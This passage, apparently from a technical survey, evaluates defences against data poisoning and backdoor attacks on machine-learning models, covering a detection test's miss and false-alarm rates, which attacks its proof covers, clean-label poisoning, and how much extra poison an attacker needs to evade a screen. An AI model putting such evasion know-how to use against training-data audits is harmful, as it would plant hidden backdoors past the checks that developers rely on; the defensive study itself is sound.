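| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 99.6% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 99.98% | 1.7% |

The test misses a smaller share of triggered images as the attack gets stronger, as the theory predicts, and it flagged at most 1.6% of clean images. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01% on the traffic signs, the attack worked 88% of the time and the test missed more than a quarter of the triggered images. The poisoning rates probably understate the amount of poison. On CIFAR-10, 0.002% is a single image, but the researchers appear to have poisoned a new random selection in each of 200 passes over the data.

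The proof applies only if the defender has clean reference data, the list of labels is fixed, and the order of the clean samples does not matter, which rules out data that drift over time. The attacker must also alter existing samples instead of adding new ones, and must give them a wrong label. These conditions exclude most of the attacks in this section.

| Attack | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
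| Patch with a changed label, as in *BadNets* | Yes, on inputs where it meets the definition |
| Koh and colleagues' attacks on filters | No, because the attacker adds samples |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' regression attacks | No, because the attacker adds points and the answers are numbers, not labels |
| Anani and colleagues' attack on De-Pois | No, because nobody trained a learner on the altered images |
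| Carlini and Wagner's attacks on detectors | No, because the training data are untouched |

Clean-label poison also falls outside the definition, but Esfandiari and colleagues tried the test on gradient matching. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, with 1.1% of the data poisoned, and the attack worked in 35% of the pairs. The test missed 9% of the attacked images and flagged 3% of clean ones. It apparently examined the images the attacker wanted the model to get wrong, not the poisoned training images. The poisoned training images carry their correct labels, so comparing the two models might not expose them.

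The proof does not contradict the impossibility results, because clean reference data give the defender the kind of information that is missing in Khaddaj and colleagues' setting. A builder with enough trusted data to train a comparable model can use the test against ordinary backdoors. The test also requires training a model on the suspect data, and the builder must keep that model out of use until the test is finished.

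### Raising the attacker's cost

A screen that an informed attacker can beat may still be useful if beating it takes more effort than the attack is worth. At a catch rate of 95%, an attacker needs 20 times as much poison to get the same amount through. An attacker who avoids detection may also have to accept weaker poison. *Localize-and-Detect* reports that attack success fell in all twelve models, by a median of 56 percentage points, when the researchers tried to hide their poison from the audit. Only two of the twelve attacks still succeeded at least 60% of the time. The researchers caution that this does not show that the audit resists evasion, since most of the attacks had stopped working.

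Carnerero-Cano and colleagues likewise found that hidden poison does less damage per point, so the attacker needs more of it. They also note that a defender who finds any poison may throw away the whole dataset, which gives the attacker a reason to be cautious even when the screen would catch only part of the poison.

The attacker sometimes needs little extra effort. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that industrial sensors often come from a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds one flaw can compromise many devices with almost no more work. The fastest attack by Koh and colleagues took 27 seconds on two processor cores to produce poison that raised the error on the Enron emails to 17%. The detectors that forced an attacker to change images by only 10% to 13% more also added little difficulty.

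A builder can measure how much harder a screen makes an informed attack by finding the least poison the attack needs to reach a chosen success rate, with and without the screen. If it needs 50 poisoned samples without the screen and 400 with it, the attacker needs eight times as much poison. This figure applies only to the best attack tried so far, and a better one can lower it.
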